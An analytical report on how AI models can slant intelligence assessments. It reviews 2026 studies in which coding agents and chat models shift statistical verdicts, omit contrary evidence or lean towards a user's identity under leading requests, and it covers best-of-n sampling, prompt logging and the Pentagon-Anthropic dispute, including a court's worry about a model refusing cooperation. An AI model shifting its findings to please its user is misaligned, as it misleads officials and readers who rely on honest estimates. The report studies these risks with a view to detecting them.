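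A model can also do every calculation correctly and still reach the verdict its user wants. In June 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues published two studies of Claude Code and Codex, AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that write and run their own programs. One study tested whether the agents could reproduce results from 54 social science papers, and the other had each agent run an open-ended statistical analysis 20 times (Vaughan 2026, *SocSci-Repro-Bench*). In the second study, a request that invited confirmation raised the share of verdicts supporting the claim from 10% to 90%. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan 2026) reports that the statistical analysis stayed the same. The agent changed its verdict by leaving out a rule for judging the results, much as American officers in Vietnam lowered their count of enemy forces by leaving out the militia.

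The first study shows what such a shift does to a reader. Vaughan reports that a confirmatory request raised Codex's accuracy on results that could be reproduced from 62% to 74%, but cut its detection of results that could not from 90% to 60%. Suppose half of the results a reader sends it are reproducible, and every verdict is either "yes" or "no". Under the ordinary request, a "yes" is right about 86% of the time:

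0.621 ÷ (0.621 + 0.10) ≈ 0.86

Under the confirmatory request, the figure falls to about 65%, because the agent now also answers "yes" for 40% of the bad results. The minister whose analyst was under pressure to find weapons likewise heard "yes" more often but could rely on it less.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, looked at which kinds of evidence allow a model to shift its findings. They gave one model, which they do not name, summaries of four invented sets of results. The first contained a real effect. The second contained an apparent effect that was due to a confounding factor, as when longer answers score better whatever they contain. The third showed convincingly that there was no effect, and the fourth came from a sample too small to tell. Each summary came with a request that was neutral, asked for complete honesty, demanded harsh criticism or told the model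 to search hard for anything significant. They collected 30 responses for each combination of summary and request, 480 in all.

A second language model, acting as judge, compared each response with the correct interpretation. It recorded whether the response was wrong about the facts and, separately, whether its tone had shifted. The share it marked as factually wrong was:

| What the results showed | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Harsh criticism | Search for significance |
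|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| A confounded effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convincingly no effect | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

When Balani and Panda asked for harsh criticism of the real effect, the model cited the sample size, or the suspiciously similar effects across different tasks, as reasons to distrust a result that was in fact sound. It did not invent contrary numbers. An official could do the same to an unwelcome assessment by asking a model only for its weaknesses, since almost any intelligence report has many.

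The 100% figure mostly reflects overconfidence rather than flattery. Those users wanted evidence that the study had found an effect, and most responses correctly refused to claim that it had. They also pointed out the small sample, but then treated the result as credible evidence of no effect, when the data could not distinguish a missing effect from an undetected one. The judge counted this as a factual error. An intelligence analyst would make the same error by reporting that a country has no weapons programme when the evidence doesn't show whether it has one. Even the request for honesty produced four such errors in 30, compared with one for the neutral request, though a difference that small could be chance.

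None of the 120 responses about confounded data contained a factual error. This is encouraging, but only the 30 responses to the request to search for significance tested the model under pressure to depart from the correct conclusion, that the apparent effect was not real. Two of the other requests applied no pressure, and the third, which demanded harsh criticism, pushed towards the correct conclusion. The flaw was also hard to overlook because the summary had marked every part of the result as failing a check.

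The tone of the responses changed much more widely than their factual conclusions. Harsh criticism changed the tone in at least 83% of responses for every type of data, including the confounded results. Asking for significance changed it in 90% of responses about the convincing null result, while the factual conclusion stayed the same every time. This might be a minor fault in an academic report, but the wording of an intelligence assessment conveys how confident the analysts are, as the dispute at Central Command over "slow progress" and "deliberate progress" showed.

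The percentages make the line between tone and fact look firmer than it is. For the real effect under harsh criticism, the judge marked 29 of the 30 responses as factually wrong, then marked all 30 as having shifted only in tone, a label its instructions reserved for responses with essentially the right conclusion. The contrast with the neutral request, where the judge found no errors, is very large and more trustworthy than the exact division between the two labels.

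Asher and colleagues tested coding agents earlier in 2026 on real data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda, the agents kept their estimates steady under ordinary requests and refused direct demands for a significant result, calling them scientific misconduct. But a less direct request led them to search through many versions of the analysis for larger effects, and the estimates rose most where the original study's design left the most choices open. An agency that tested its model only with blunt demands could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

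### What the model is told about the user

A user may influence the findings without asking for a particular answer. Two studies from August 2026 examined how models respond when told only who is asking.

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, gave seven models invented breaches of international law, such as the bombing of an apartment building, and asked them to classify the act, judge its severity or defend one side. The user introduced herself as a law student from the attacking country in some runs and from the country under attack in others. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model, 21% of response pairs moved towards the user's country and 9% moved away from it, a net shift of 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. This was the largest net shift among the seven models and the only statistically significant one; the smallest was 0.03.

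Nationality still changed the responses a good deal, but seldom in a consistent direction. Both Qwen models tested, however, treated the attacker significantly more gently when the user came from the attacking country than when the user gave no nationality. In both model families with a larger and a smaller version, the larger one had the higher net shift, as Allen and Peterson's findings would predict. The differences are too small to be strong evidence.

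The study mainly examined biases that a model shows whoever is asking. Abboud and colleagues swapped the attacker and the victim in otherwise identical scenarios and scored how differently a model treated the two versions. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about fictional or uncontroversial ones, and the two Qwen models were particularly uneven when China was involved. Some differences reflected information an analyst would want, rather than prejudice. For example, one model accepted that Saudi Arabia had dropped a 2,000-pound bomb but objected that Yemen's forces had no means of doing so.

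Political identity had a much stronger effect in Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items about American policy disputes, each written to contain evidence for both sides. In some runs, each model received only a description of the user's political type, such as a strongly religious conservative. In others, it received a paragraph in which the user argued for one side but did not state a political identity. Three models, including two of the 13, scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

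All 13 models shifted towards the views they associated with the user's political type, even though the user had expressed no opinion. Responses to right-leaning and left-leaning users moved 15.8 points apart for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and 4.0 points apart for Mistral Small 3.2, from a French company. The order was nearly reversed when the user stated an opinion. Mistral's responses moved 8.3 points apart, while Kimi's moved away from the user's opinion. Kimi would have looked fairly resistant in a test that used only stated opinions.

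Responses shaped by identity were also harder to spot. The scoring models marked 9% of ordinary responses as leaving out one side's facts or arguments, compared with 20% when the model had information about the user's political type and 28% when the user stated an opinion. An intelligence tool would often have similar information, since a login might show whether a question came from the defence ministry or the foreign ministry. Fu and colleagues did not test official job titles, though, and a model may have weaker associations with these than with political types.

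The two studies used different models and scales, so their results cannot be compared directly. Part of the contrast probably comes from the task. Fu and colleagues asked for an opinion on a dispute with no correct answer, while Abboud and colleagues mostly asked for legal analysis of fixed facts. The model-assigned scores in Fu and colleagues' study are also imperfect, as they agreed only moderately with human ratings of 100 of the responses.

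It is also debatable whether these shifts are sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, point out that the word implies an attempt to win approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the responses that way. Tests that describe the user may also pick up ordinary personalisation, such as giving a law student more legal detail. They prefer a plainer term, such as "response alignment". Their criticism applies most clearly to tests that describe the user. It affects Allen and Peterson's result less, because a fall in an estimate is an error whether or not anyone feels flattered. Politicisation also depends on what shaped the judgement, so an assessment can be politicised even if its reader never notices that it was written to suit her.

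### From statistics to secret reporting

The experiments covered a wide range of models, but many will be out of date by the time an agency approves one for classified work.

| Study | Models tested | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Peterson | GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and o4-mini; Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4; Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash; Grok-4 and Grok-4 Fast | Invented hospital and shop records |
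| Balani and Panda | One unnamed model | Summaries of invented results |
| Abboud and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B and 20B, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3.5 122B and 397B, MiniMax M2.7 | Invented breaches of international law |
| Fu and colleagues | 13 models, including o4-mini, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and Gemma 4 31B | American policy disputes |

The problem has not clearly gone away in newer models. The June tests of coding agents found large shifts four months after Allen and Peterson's paper, and some of the models that Abboud and Fu tested came out in 2026. More reassuringly, Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance, though the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. These figures come from Anthropic's own automatic classifier, and the conversations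 were quite unlike intelligence work. The variation is still informative, because the rate was highest for spirituality, where nobody can check the answer.

Allen and Peterson limit their claims to formal data analysis with a well-defined question and a known answer. Intelligence reporting seldom has either. An analyst might have to decide whether a foreign general's remark was an order, a boast or a deception. She has no formula for how much weight to give the remark, and she may never learn which it was.

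Ambiguous evidence probably gives a model more room to shift its findings. Asher and colleagues' agents inflated their estimates most where the analysis was most flexible, and Balani and Panda's model made most of its errors about the sample that was too small. The mathematics also supports this, because training amplifies agreement least where a model is already almost certain of its answer, and a model is unlikely to be certain about a secret programme that its training data never mentioned. In 2002, for example, specialists disagreed about whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges or rocket casings. A model asked to show that they were for centrifuges could have argued from real evidence, such as their unusually precise specifications, and left out the rocket explanation without stating anything false.

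Other differences make a shift less likely or easier to catch. Officials rarely announce that they want to show something, and a subtler hint may have a weaker effect. Agencies can give a model standing instructions to follow their analytic standards, and analysts who know the subject will read its drafts. Balani and Panda's confounded data also suggest that a clearly stated flaw can keep a model from shifting its conclusion. If the file on Curveball had prominently noted that colleagues thought he was inventing things, a model might have repeated the warning even to a user who wanted his story to be true. That depends on someone having put the warning in the file.

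The experimenters could measure a shift because they also had the neutral answer. An official who asks a model only once, in words that reveal what she hopes to hear, has no neutral answer to compare. If the model's estimate is 2%, she cannot tell from the text that a neutral request would have produced 8%.

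## How commissioners can steer a machine-generated assessment

An official can get the conclusion she wants from a language model without editing its text. The model's tendency to please may help her, but even without that tendency, its answers depend on decisions people make. They write the question and the standing instructions, choose which document collections the system can use, pick and adjust the model, and decide which of its answers to pass on. These decisions are unavoidable, and most will be innocent. No published case shows an official using them to slant a machine-generated assessment, but the way these systems work makes it possible, and each method has a precedent in human analysis.

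### The question

Suppose the White House had put its 2025 question about Venezuela to a model. It could have asked whether the government directed Tren de Aragua, or what evidence there was that it did. Because the second question covers only supporting evidence, a model could answer it accurately by listing contacts between officials and gang members, without mentioning that Venezuelan forces had treated the gang as a threat. Strictly speaking, this is not directional framing, because the question has changed.

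The commissioner or an aide chooses the wording of a request, as the Bush administration did when it kept asking for links between Iraq and al-Qaida. Human analysts could resist, as the CIA did over al-Qaida and the National Intelligence Council did over Venezuela. For a formal estimate, a national intelligence officer also writes the terms of reference, so the commissioner does not make the final decision on what the analysts will examine. An official using an AI system needs nobody's agreement and can rephrase her request as often as she likes. If the agency keeps a log, it will include her requests, but the finished assessment need not, so its readers may never learn exactly what she asked.

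### The standing instructions

Software built on a language model usually places standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each user's question. These cover what role the model should play, how long its answers should be and how it should treat doubtful evidence. The supplier may write part of the prompt, and the agency's technical staff or a contractor can add to it. The analyst using the tool often cannot see either part.

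Commissioners can steer an assessment with instructions that could pass for sensible house style. An instruction to write plainly and avoid hedging would remove signs of uncertainty from every draft, as editors did when they cut "we judge" from the public version of the Iraq estimate. An instruction to give most weight to officers in the field would make the model repeat the habit that congressmen blamed for Central Command's optimism.

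*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) recounts that Israeli intelligence had reports in 1973 of Egyptian and Syrian preparations for war. But it worked from an assumption, known as the *conceptzia*, that Syria would not go to war without Egypt and that Egypt would wait until it had air superiority. It therefore underestimated the importance of warnings that did not fit. This was probably an honest error rather than politicisation. If someone wrote such a rule into a system prompt, it would affect every user's answers at once, including those of analysts who did not know about it and so could not challenge it. Unlike an unwritten assumption, though, the rule would be recorded in a file with an author and a date.

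### The documents

An analyst's tool often searches a store of reports and gives the model the passages that best match the question, so the model can draw on them as well as on what it learned in training. Data managers and security officers decide which collections the tool can search. Users may be able to narrow the search by date or source, or attach their own files.

Douglas Feith's staff at the Pentagon did something similar by hand in 2002, when they drew conclusions from raw reports that the agencies' analysts had already discounted. Curveball's case shows how restricting the sources a system searches could mislead without anyone intending it. His stories reached the Americans as formal reports, while some of the doubts about him were in emails between colleagues. A system that searched only formal reports would have found many of his claims but few of the doubts about him.

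Graves, a professor of intelligence studies, stresses that such a system selects and ranks reports before the analyst begins to reason. A policymaker may then assume the result came straight from the evidence. The system can record which collections it searched and which passages it used, but the assessment contains no sign of a document the system could not access. There are good reasons to restrict access to some documents, above all to protect the people who supplied the information. The restriction is harder to defend if it mostly affects reports that contradict the government.

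### When unwelcome reports leave the archive

Withdrawing a report can change the files an AI system searches. If the CIA removes the reports it withdrew in February 2026 from those files, its systems will no longer find them. The agency has not said whether it will remove them. This effect is an inference from how the technology works, and nobody has documented it in an intelligence service.

Suppose an agency has a file of ten finished papers on one country, five welcome to the government and five unwelcome. It withdraws two of the unwelcome papers, leaving five to three. Over the next year, a system drafts four new papers from the file, each following the majority view, and the agency adds them to it. Nine of the twelve papers, or three-quarters, now support the welcome view, up from half, although collectors have learned nothing new. A later analyst could reasonably mistake this for a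 growing consensus.

A model trained on the archive would change more slowly, because it would keep traces of a withdrawn paper until the agency trained a replacement without that paper. The loop would also be weaker if the system could still search the raw reports behind the withdrawn papers. Some withdrawals protect later work, since a model should not draw on Curveball's stories as if they were sound. An agency can get the same protection by keeping the paper and attaching the reason for its withdrawal, so that the system finds both.

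### The model and its tuning

Different models can give different answers to the same question from the same documents. In the experiments on breaches of international law, for instance, two Chinese models were particularly uneven when China was involved. Procurement officials choose the supplier, and technical staff choose the version. They can also tune the model by training it further on examples they select.

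An agency might tune a model on ten years of papers that passed its managers' review, to teach it the house style. If the managers questioned unwelcome drafts harder than welcome ones, as Pillar describes, the approved papers will favour welcome conclusions, and the model may learn that bias too, even if nobody intended it. When people wrote the drafts, leaders could get a similar result by choosing the authors, as the organisers of Team B did, or by promoting managers who produced the conclusions they wanted, as critics accused Robert Gates of doing.

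Tuning a model leaves behind a contract, a version number and a set of training examples. Its effect is much harder to inspect because it lies in small changes to billions of numbers. Nobody can read these like an instruction, so someone has to test the model to find the effect. Tuning is also a slow way to influence a single assessment, and few commissioners control it directly. An official with access to several models can try a different one instead.

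### One answer out of ten

A language model normally picks each word partly by chance from those it rates as likely, so the same request can produce different conclusions on different runs. Suppose that a model gives the wanted answer to a certain question in one run out of five. The chance that ten independent runs all fail to produce it is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.11. So

chance of at least one wanted answer = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

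An official who can spare the time for ten runs will therefore probably get a paper that supports her, from a model that usually disagrees with her. The same formula gives these chances for other cases:

| Chance of the wanted answer in one run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

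A reader who receives only the chosen paper cannot tell. It is a real output of the model, with no edits, and it may cite real reports. The minister from the earlier example can show the cost. She again starts at 50%, and the model is as reliable as her analyst was before the pressure, so a single run gives a "yes" for only one false claim in five. If an aide runs the model ten times and forwards any "yes" he gets, he will have one to forward for nearly every true claim and for 89% of false ones:

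chance that the claim is true after a chosen "yes" ≈ 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.89 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

That is less informative than the "yes" of the analyst under pressure, which still justified an estimate of 58%.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but real runs are only partly independent. They share a model and a set of documents, so an error in one is likely to recur in the others. If a model gives the same verdict every time, more runs will not help the aide. He can restore variety by rewording the question or switching models between runs, which combines several kinds of steering.

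Officials could already choose among human answers, which is what Morgan Muir's warning about agencies as lily pads describes. But an official who asked ten analysts and ignored nine would leave nine witnesses, any of whom might complain, as an analyst at Central Command did in 2015. If the official instead ran a model ten times and discarded nine of the results, the only trace would be log entries, if those were kept. Producing several drafts and keeping the clearest is also ordinary good practice, and some software does it automatically. When the drafts reach different conclusions, the honest course is to report the split. A sentence such as "Two runs in ten supported this judgement" would give the minister most of what she needs.

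### Neutrality by contract

The American government has written rules about slanted models, though it aimed them at suppliers. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

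The government argued that developers had already built their politics into their products. One example was a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. The concern is reasonable for intelligence too, because a supplier who trained a slant into a model could affect every agency that bought it. The principle of truthfulness closely resembles the agencies' own analytic standards.

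But the order lets commissioners steer an assessment. It forbids developers to build in partisan judgements on purpose unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily see them. An official who asks for a one-sided paper has prompted such judgements. And the user who can see them is the person operating the system, who may not be the person who reads the assessment.

In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies to obtain basic documents from every supplier, such as its rules on acceptable use and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies that want more assurance may ask for the system prompts, the results of bias tests, any changes a reseller has made and features that show where an answer came from. An investigator looking for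 a slanted assessment would want most of this material. However, Vought exempted national security systems, which include those used for intelligence activities, and only encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. The guidance lapses after two years unless his office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its own buyers in May 2026.

Brookings, an American research institute, published a commentary on the question of what freedom from ideological dogma means in practice. The agency buying the model is the first to decide. If a supplier fails to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. A supplier might therefore train its model to avoid answers that the government in power would call biased, including some that the evidence supports. There is no public evidence that any supplier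 has done so.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went to court after a dispute over whether a supplier may restrict how the government uses its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

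Neither restriction would have stopped an official from asking Claude for a slanted assessment. Limiting Claude to "lawful" uses would not have stopped this either, since the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2007 that Feith's office had acted legally. The dispute matters for assessments because it helped settle who can set limits on a model.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic in February 2026 that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued on CNBC in November that weapons developers make up the military's supply chain, so software that they may not use for weapons puts that chain at risk. His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and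 decline its business, but objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on. The argument against supplier control has some democratic force, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the restrictions reflected what the models could do reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He agreed that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. In March the Pentagon went further and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, days after Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

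The courts split over the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled one unlawful, mainly because she found the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, partly because it had once refused to answer researchers' questions at another agency. Lin had noted that this agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge believed the law required malicious intent, which nobody had found.

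Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. No decision had been reported going into December 2026. At that point the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocked the broader measures. The Pentagon's agencies include the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, but not the CIA.

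One possible safeguard is to train a model to give its neutral estimate even when the user has asked it to prove a point, but the appeals court's reasoning could discourage suppliers from doing so. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that, in the majority's view, the way a supplier trains a model can constrain operations even if the supplier has no access to the model after delivery. A supplier could worry that the Pentagon would treat this safeguard as a risk too, although the judges considered no such case. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 adds to the pressure because, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, it lets the government end contracts with suppliers who repeatedly act in ways "inconsistent with" administration policy.

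AI suppliers would be poorly placed to keep assessments honest. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Few people would also want a private company to decide which intelligence judgements are slanted.

The CIA plans to buy AI models from several suppliers. Ellis explained that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI, Defense One reported. Analysts could put the same question to all of the models and notice when one answer differed from the rest, but an official could also use them to find the model that agreed with her.

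### What a log could show, and to whom

Politicisation is much easier to investigate when a model, rather than a person, wrote the assessment. Pillar thought it so hard to prove in a human service because nobody can rerun the service under a different policy. An investigator can come close to doing that with a model by replacing the logged request with a neutral one, keeping everything else the same and running it fifty times. If the published conclusion appears in only four of the fifty runs, the original wording or chance probably produced it. A complete log would also contain the question, the standing instructions, the passages the system found and every discarded draft. The investigators at Central Command, by contrast, could rarely learn why a text had changed.

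Graves writes that an agency can pause, copy and question a model in ways it could never use on an officer. She argues that an agency that can inspect its systems will find it hard to defend not doing so.

Rerunning a request with different wording and comparing the answers works only if the agency has kept the version of the model and the documents used for the original assessment. The comparison cannot account for unrecorded conversations or for questions an aide typed into a different system. It can show that the wording changed the answer, but not that anyone intended this. Ten runs in a log may mean that an official was trying to get a particular conclusion, or that an analyst was trying to fix the formatting.

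Who can read the records matters more than any of these limits, because if only the people steering an assessment can read them, the records mainly help those people learn which wording works. The version of Claude for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. Graves proposes a cleared officer inside each agency who would track which systems handled which data, which assessments they helped to shape and how their answers shifted under pressure, so that the agency knew which judgements to reopen. She is mainly worried about a model that misleads its employer, but the same records would reveal an official who used a model to mislead a reader. The officer would still work for the agency's head, and if the head wanted the slanted conclusion, the officer would be as vulnerable as Michael Collins was at the National Intelligence Council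 in 2025. It would be safer for an inspector general or a congressional committee to read the records, provided the agency let them see everything.

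## How machine-generated assessments affect analysts and policymakers

A log of prompts can help an investigator determine how someone steered an assessment, but officials may have already acted on it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American troops prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that a chatbot had helped produce. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

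The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* summarises CNN's account of the incident, which four people described to the network. An analyst in Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intercepted communications and open-source information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a report, which circulated across the military. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and realised that the report was false.

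Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone wanted this answer, so it was probably an honest error rather than politicisation. But the second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Most people would treat an answer in a chat window with some caution, but according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, the analyst had AI put the finding into a standard intelligence format, which readers associate with checked work. A slanted answer could spread the same way.

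### Working from a machine's draft

An analyst who starts from a machine's draft sees a conclusion before forming her own. This is likely to cause anchoring, the tendency of a first number or wording to influence later judgements. Anchoring can occur even when the first number is obviously irrelevant. In an experiment published in 2006, German legal professionals rolled dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled 9 chose sentences of about eight months on average, and those who rolled 3 chose about five months. A model's draft is much more persuasive than a dice roll because it includes reasons and often sources.

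Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It can lead people to follow the output even when other evidence contradicts it, or to overlook something because it was missing from the output. The second mistake is harder for an analyst to avoid. She can check a claim in a draft against its source, but to find out what is missing from the draft she has to search the files herself, which is the work the model was supposed to save her.

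Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a security setting before most agencies had language models. In their study, published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The people who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

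The experiment's participants were members of the public, not analysts, and identifying an aircraft is far simpler than judging a government's intentions. Still, the risk was highest among people who knew a little about AI, which is a reason for concern about rapid adoption. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million American defence personnel used the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. Many of them probably had that level of knowledge by then.

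In June 2026, the CIA's journal published a research note that describes generative AI as a "co-author of analytic reasoning". The note argues that earlier tools mostly gave analysts more data or faster access to it, while a language model also suggests hypotheses and ways of framing a problem, so it influences an analyst's thinking well before she reaches a conclusion. Her role then shifts towards judging the model's reasoning, which she may simply accept under time pressure. The note also warns that junior analysts could lose some of the discussions with mentors that teach them to judge evidence, and that models may push everyone towards the most common interpretation.

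The note offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, and its author was not speaking for the agency. It acknowledges that human colleagues also frame problems for each other. Its point about training is perhaps the most worrying in the long run, because an analyst who has rarely built an assessment herself has less experience to draw on when judging a polished draft.

Departing from the draft may also cost her more than following it. If she accepts the machine's conclusion and it is wrong, she can share the blame with the system and with whoever approved it. If she rejects it and is wrong, people will ask why she overruled it. Suppose the first mistake costs her 1 unit and the second 1.5, and *p* is the chance, in her view, that she is right and the machine is wrong. She will depart from the draft only if

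1.5 × (1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > 0.6

An analyst may have to give more justification for rejecting a machine-generated draft than for accepting it. She would then still correct a plain error, but would let the draft stand when she thought it only slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Her managers could remove the difference by asking for the same justification for either decision.

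### How a draft could become a tool of pressure

Suppose an analyst concludes that an allied army will probably lose a city, and her manager would prefer a more hopeful paper. He asks a model why the army might hold the city, gets five pages with references, and sends them to her as the model's competing assessment. He has not ordered her to change anything, but she now has to respond to a document that appears neutral because a computer has no career or known politics.

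Rebutting a machine-generated assessment can take much more effort than producing one. If a manager generates five pages in two minutes, and they contain 40 claims that each take ten minutes to check, an analyst needs almost seven hours to rebut them. The manager can send another version the next morning. Earlier efforts to challenge or change assessments took more work. Critics of the CIA who wanted a rival estimate in 1976 had to assemble a panel of experts and get the agency's head to agree. The editors at Central Command had to write their changes themselves.

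The manager may sincerely believe that he has obtained an independent opinion, without realising that he asked for only one side. He would then pass his preference on to the analyst without knowing that he had one, and an inquiry that asked witnesses about deliberate pressure would find none.

No public account describes a manager using a machine's draft like this, so for now it is only a plausible risk. Cases could easily stay hidden, because the work is secret and an analyst might regard the exchange as ordinary disagreement. The nearest evidence comes from The Indian Express, which reported some intelligence officials as saying that analysts now have to write and circulate reports more quickly because AI tools have spread so fast. That pressure does not favour any particular conclusion, but it leaves less time for rebuttals.

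The analyst could respond by asking to see the manager's prompt, then putting the question to the model several times in neutral terms. If the model usually supported her, she could show that her finding did not come from a dislike of the policy, a charge that human analysts find very hard to disprove. She may also have formal rights to object, but asking for a prompt is a smaller and less risky step. An agency would be much harder to pressure in this way if every analyst, and not only managers, could see the prompts behind a draft.

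### Experiments on people who take AI advice

In March 2026, Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues at Stanford published a study in *Science* suggesting that a model's tendency to agree changes what people believe or do. According to WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026), the 11 leading AI systems the researchers tested approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did. About 2,400 people also discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot, and those who talked to an excessively agreeable one came away more convinced that they were right. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) adds that they became less empathetic but still preferred the agreeable version.

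Lee said that making the chatbot's delivery more neutral without changing its content made no difference. An agency could easily instruct its model to write in a dry, official style. If the finding carries over to intelligence work, the model's assessments would sound less flattering but have the same effect.

The study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues does not show whether people would have judged better without AI. As Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, it compared a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic with one instructed to be the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included people who got no advice.

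The researchers recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, forecasting a company's earnings and estimating a tax bill. In each task, participants read the problem and indicated which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary consumer products, and the other was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Both versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for some conversations and on its older GPT-4o for others.

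The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it tended to agree with participants and flatter them in all 30 tasks. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without advice, the two groups' average choices were about one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely choices vary) apart, and the conversation narrowed this gap by about a fifth. In tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors also shrank slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations.

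Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people further apart. They were probably wrong because 38% of the considerations were still against the option the participant favoured, and some of those were new to the participant. A person who favours one option has usually thought of the main reasons for it, so an unfamiliar reason against it may carry more weight than another reason in favour.

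Sycophancy still did some harm. The more agreeable version gave supporting considerations 77% of the time and barely narrowed the gap. It also reduced errors less than the ordinary chatbot did, though the difference was not always statistically significant, and it increased participants' certainty more. That combination would be dangerous in intelligence, where officials need to know how far to trust a judgement.

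Some of the tasks resemble intelligence questions. In one, participants started with a probability, saw a piece of evidence and had to revise the probability correctly, as the minister in the earlier example did. In another, they combined reports from two intermediaries who had seen different amounts of evidence. But the instructions contained all the information participants needed, nobody was trying to deceive them about the evidence, and a correct answer existed. Participants had formed their leanings minutes earlier and could often earn a bonus for getting the answer right. An official who has defended a policy in public for a year has a much stronger leaning, and the right answer may leave her worse off.

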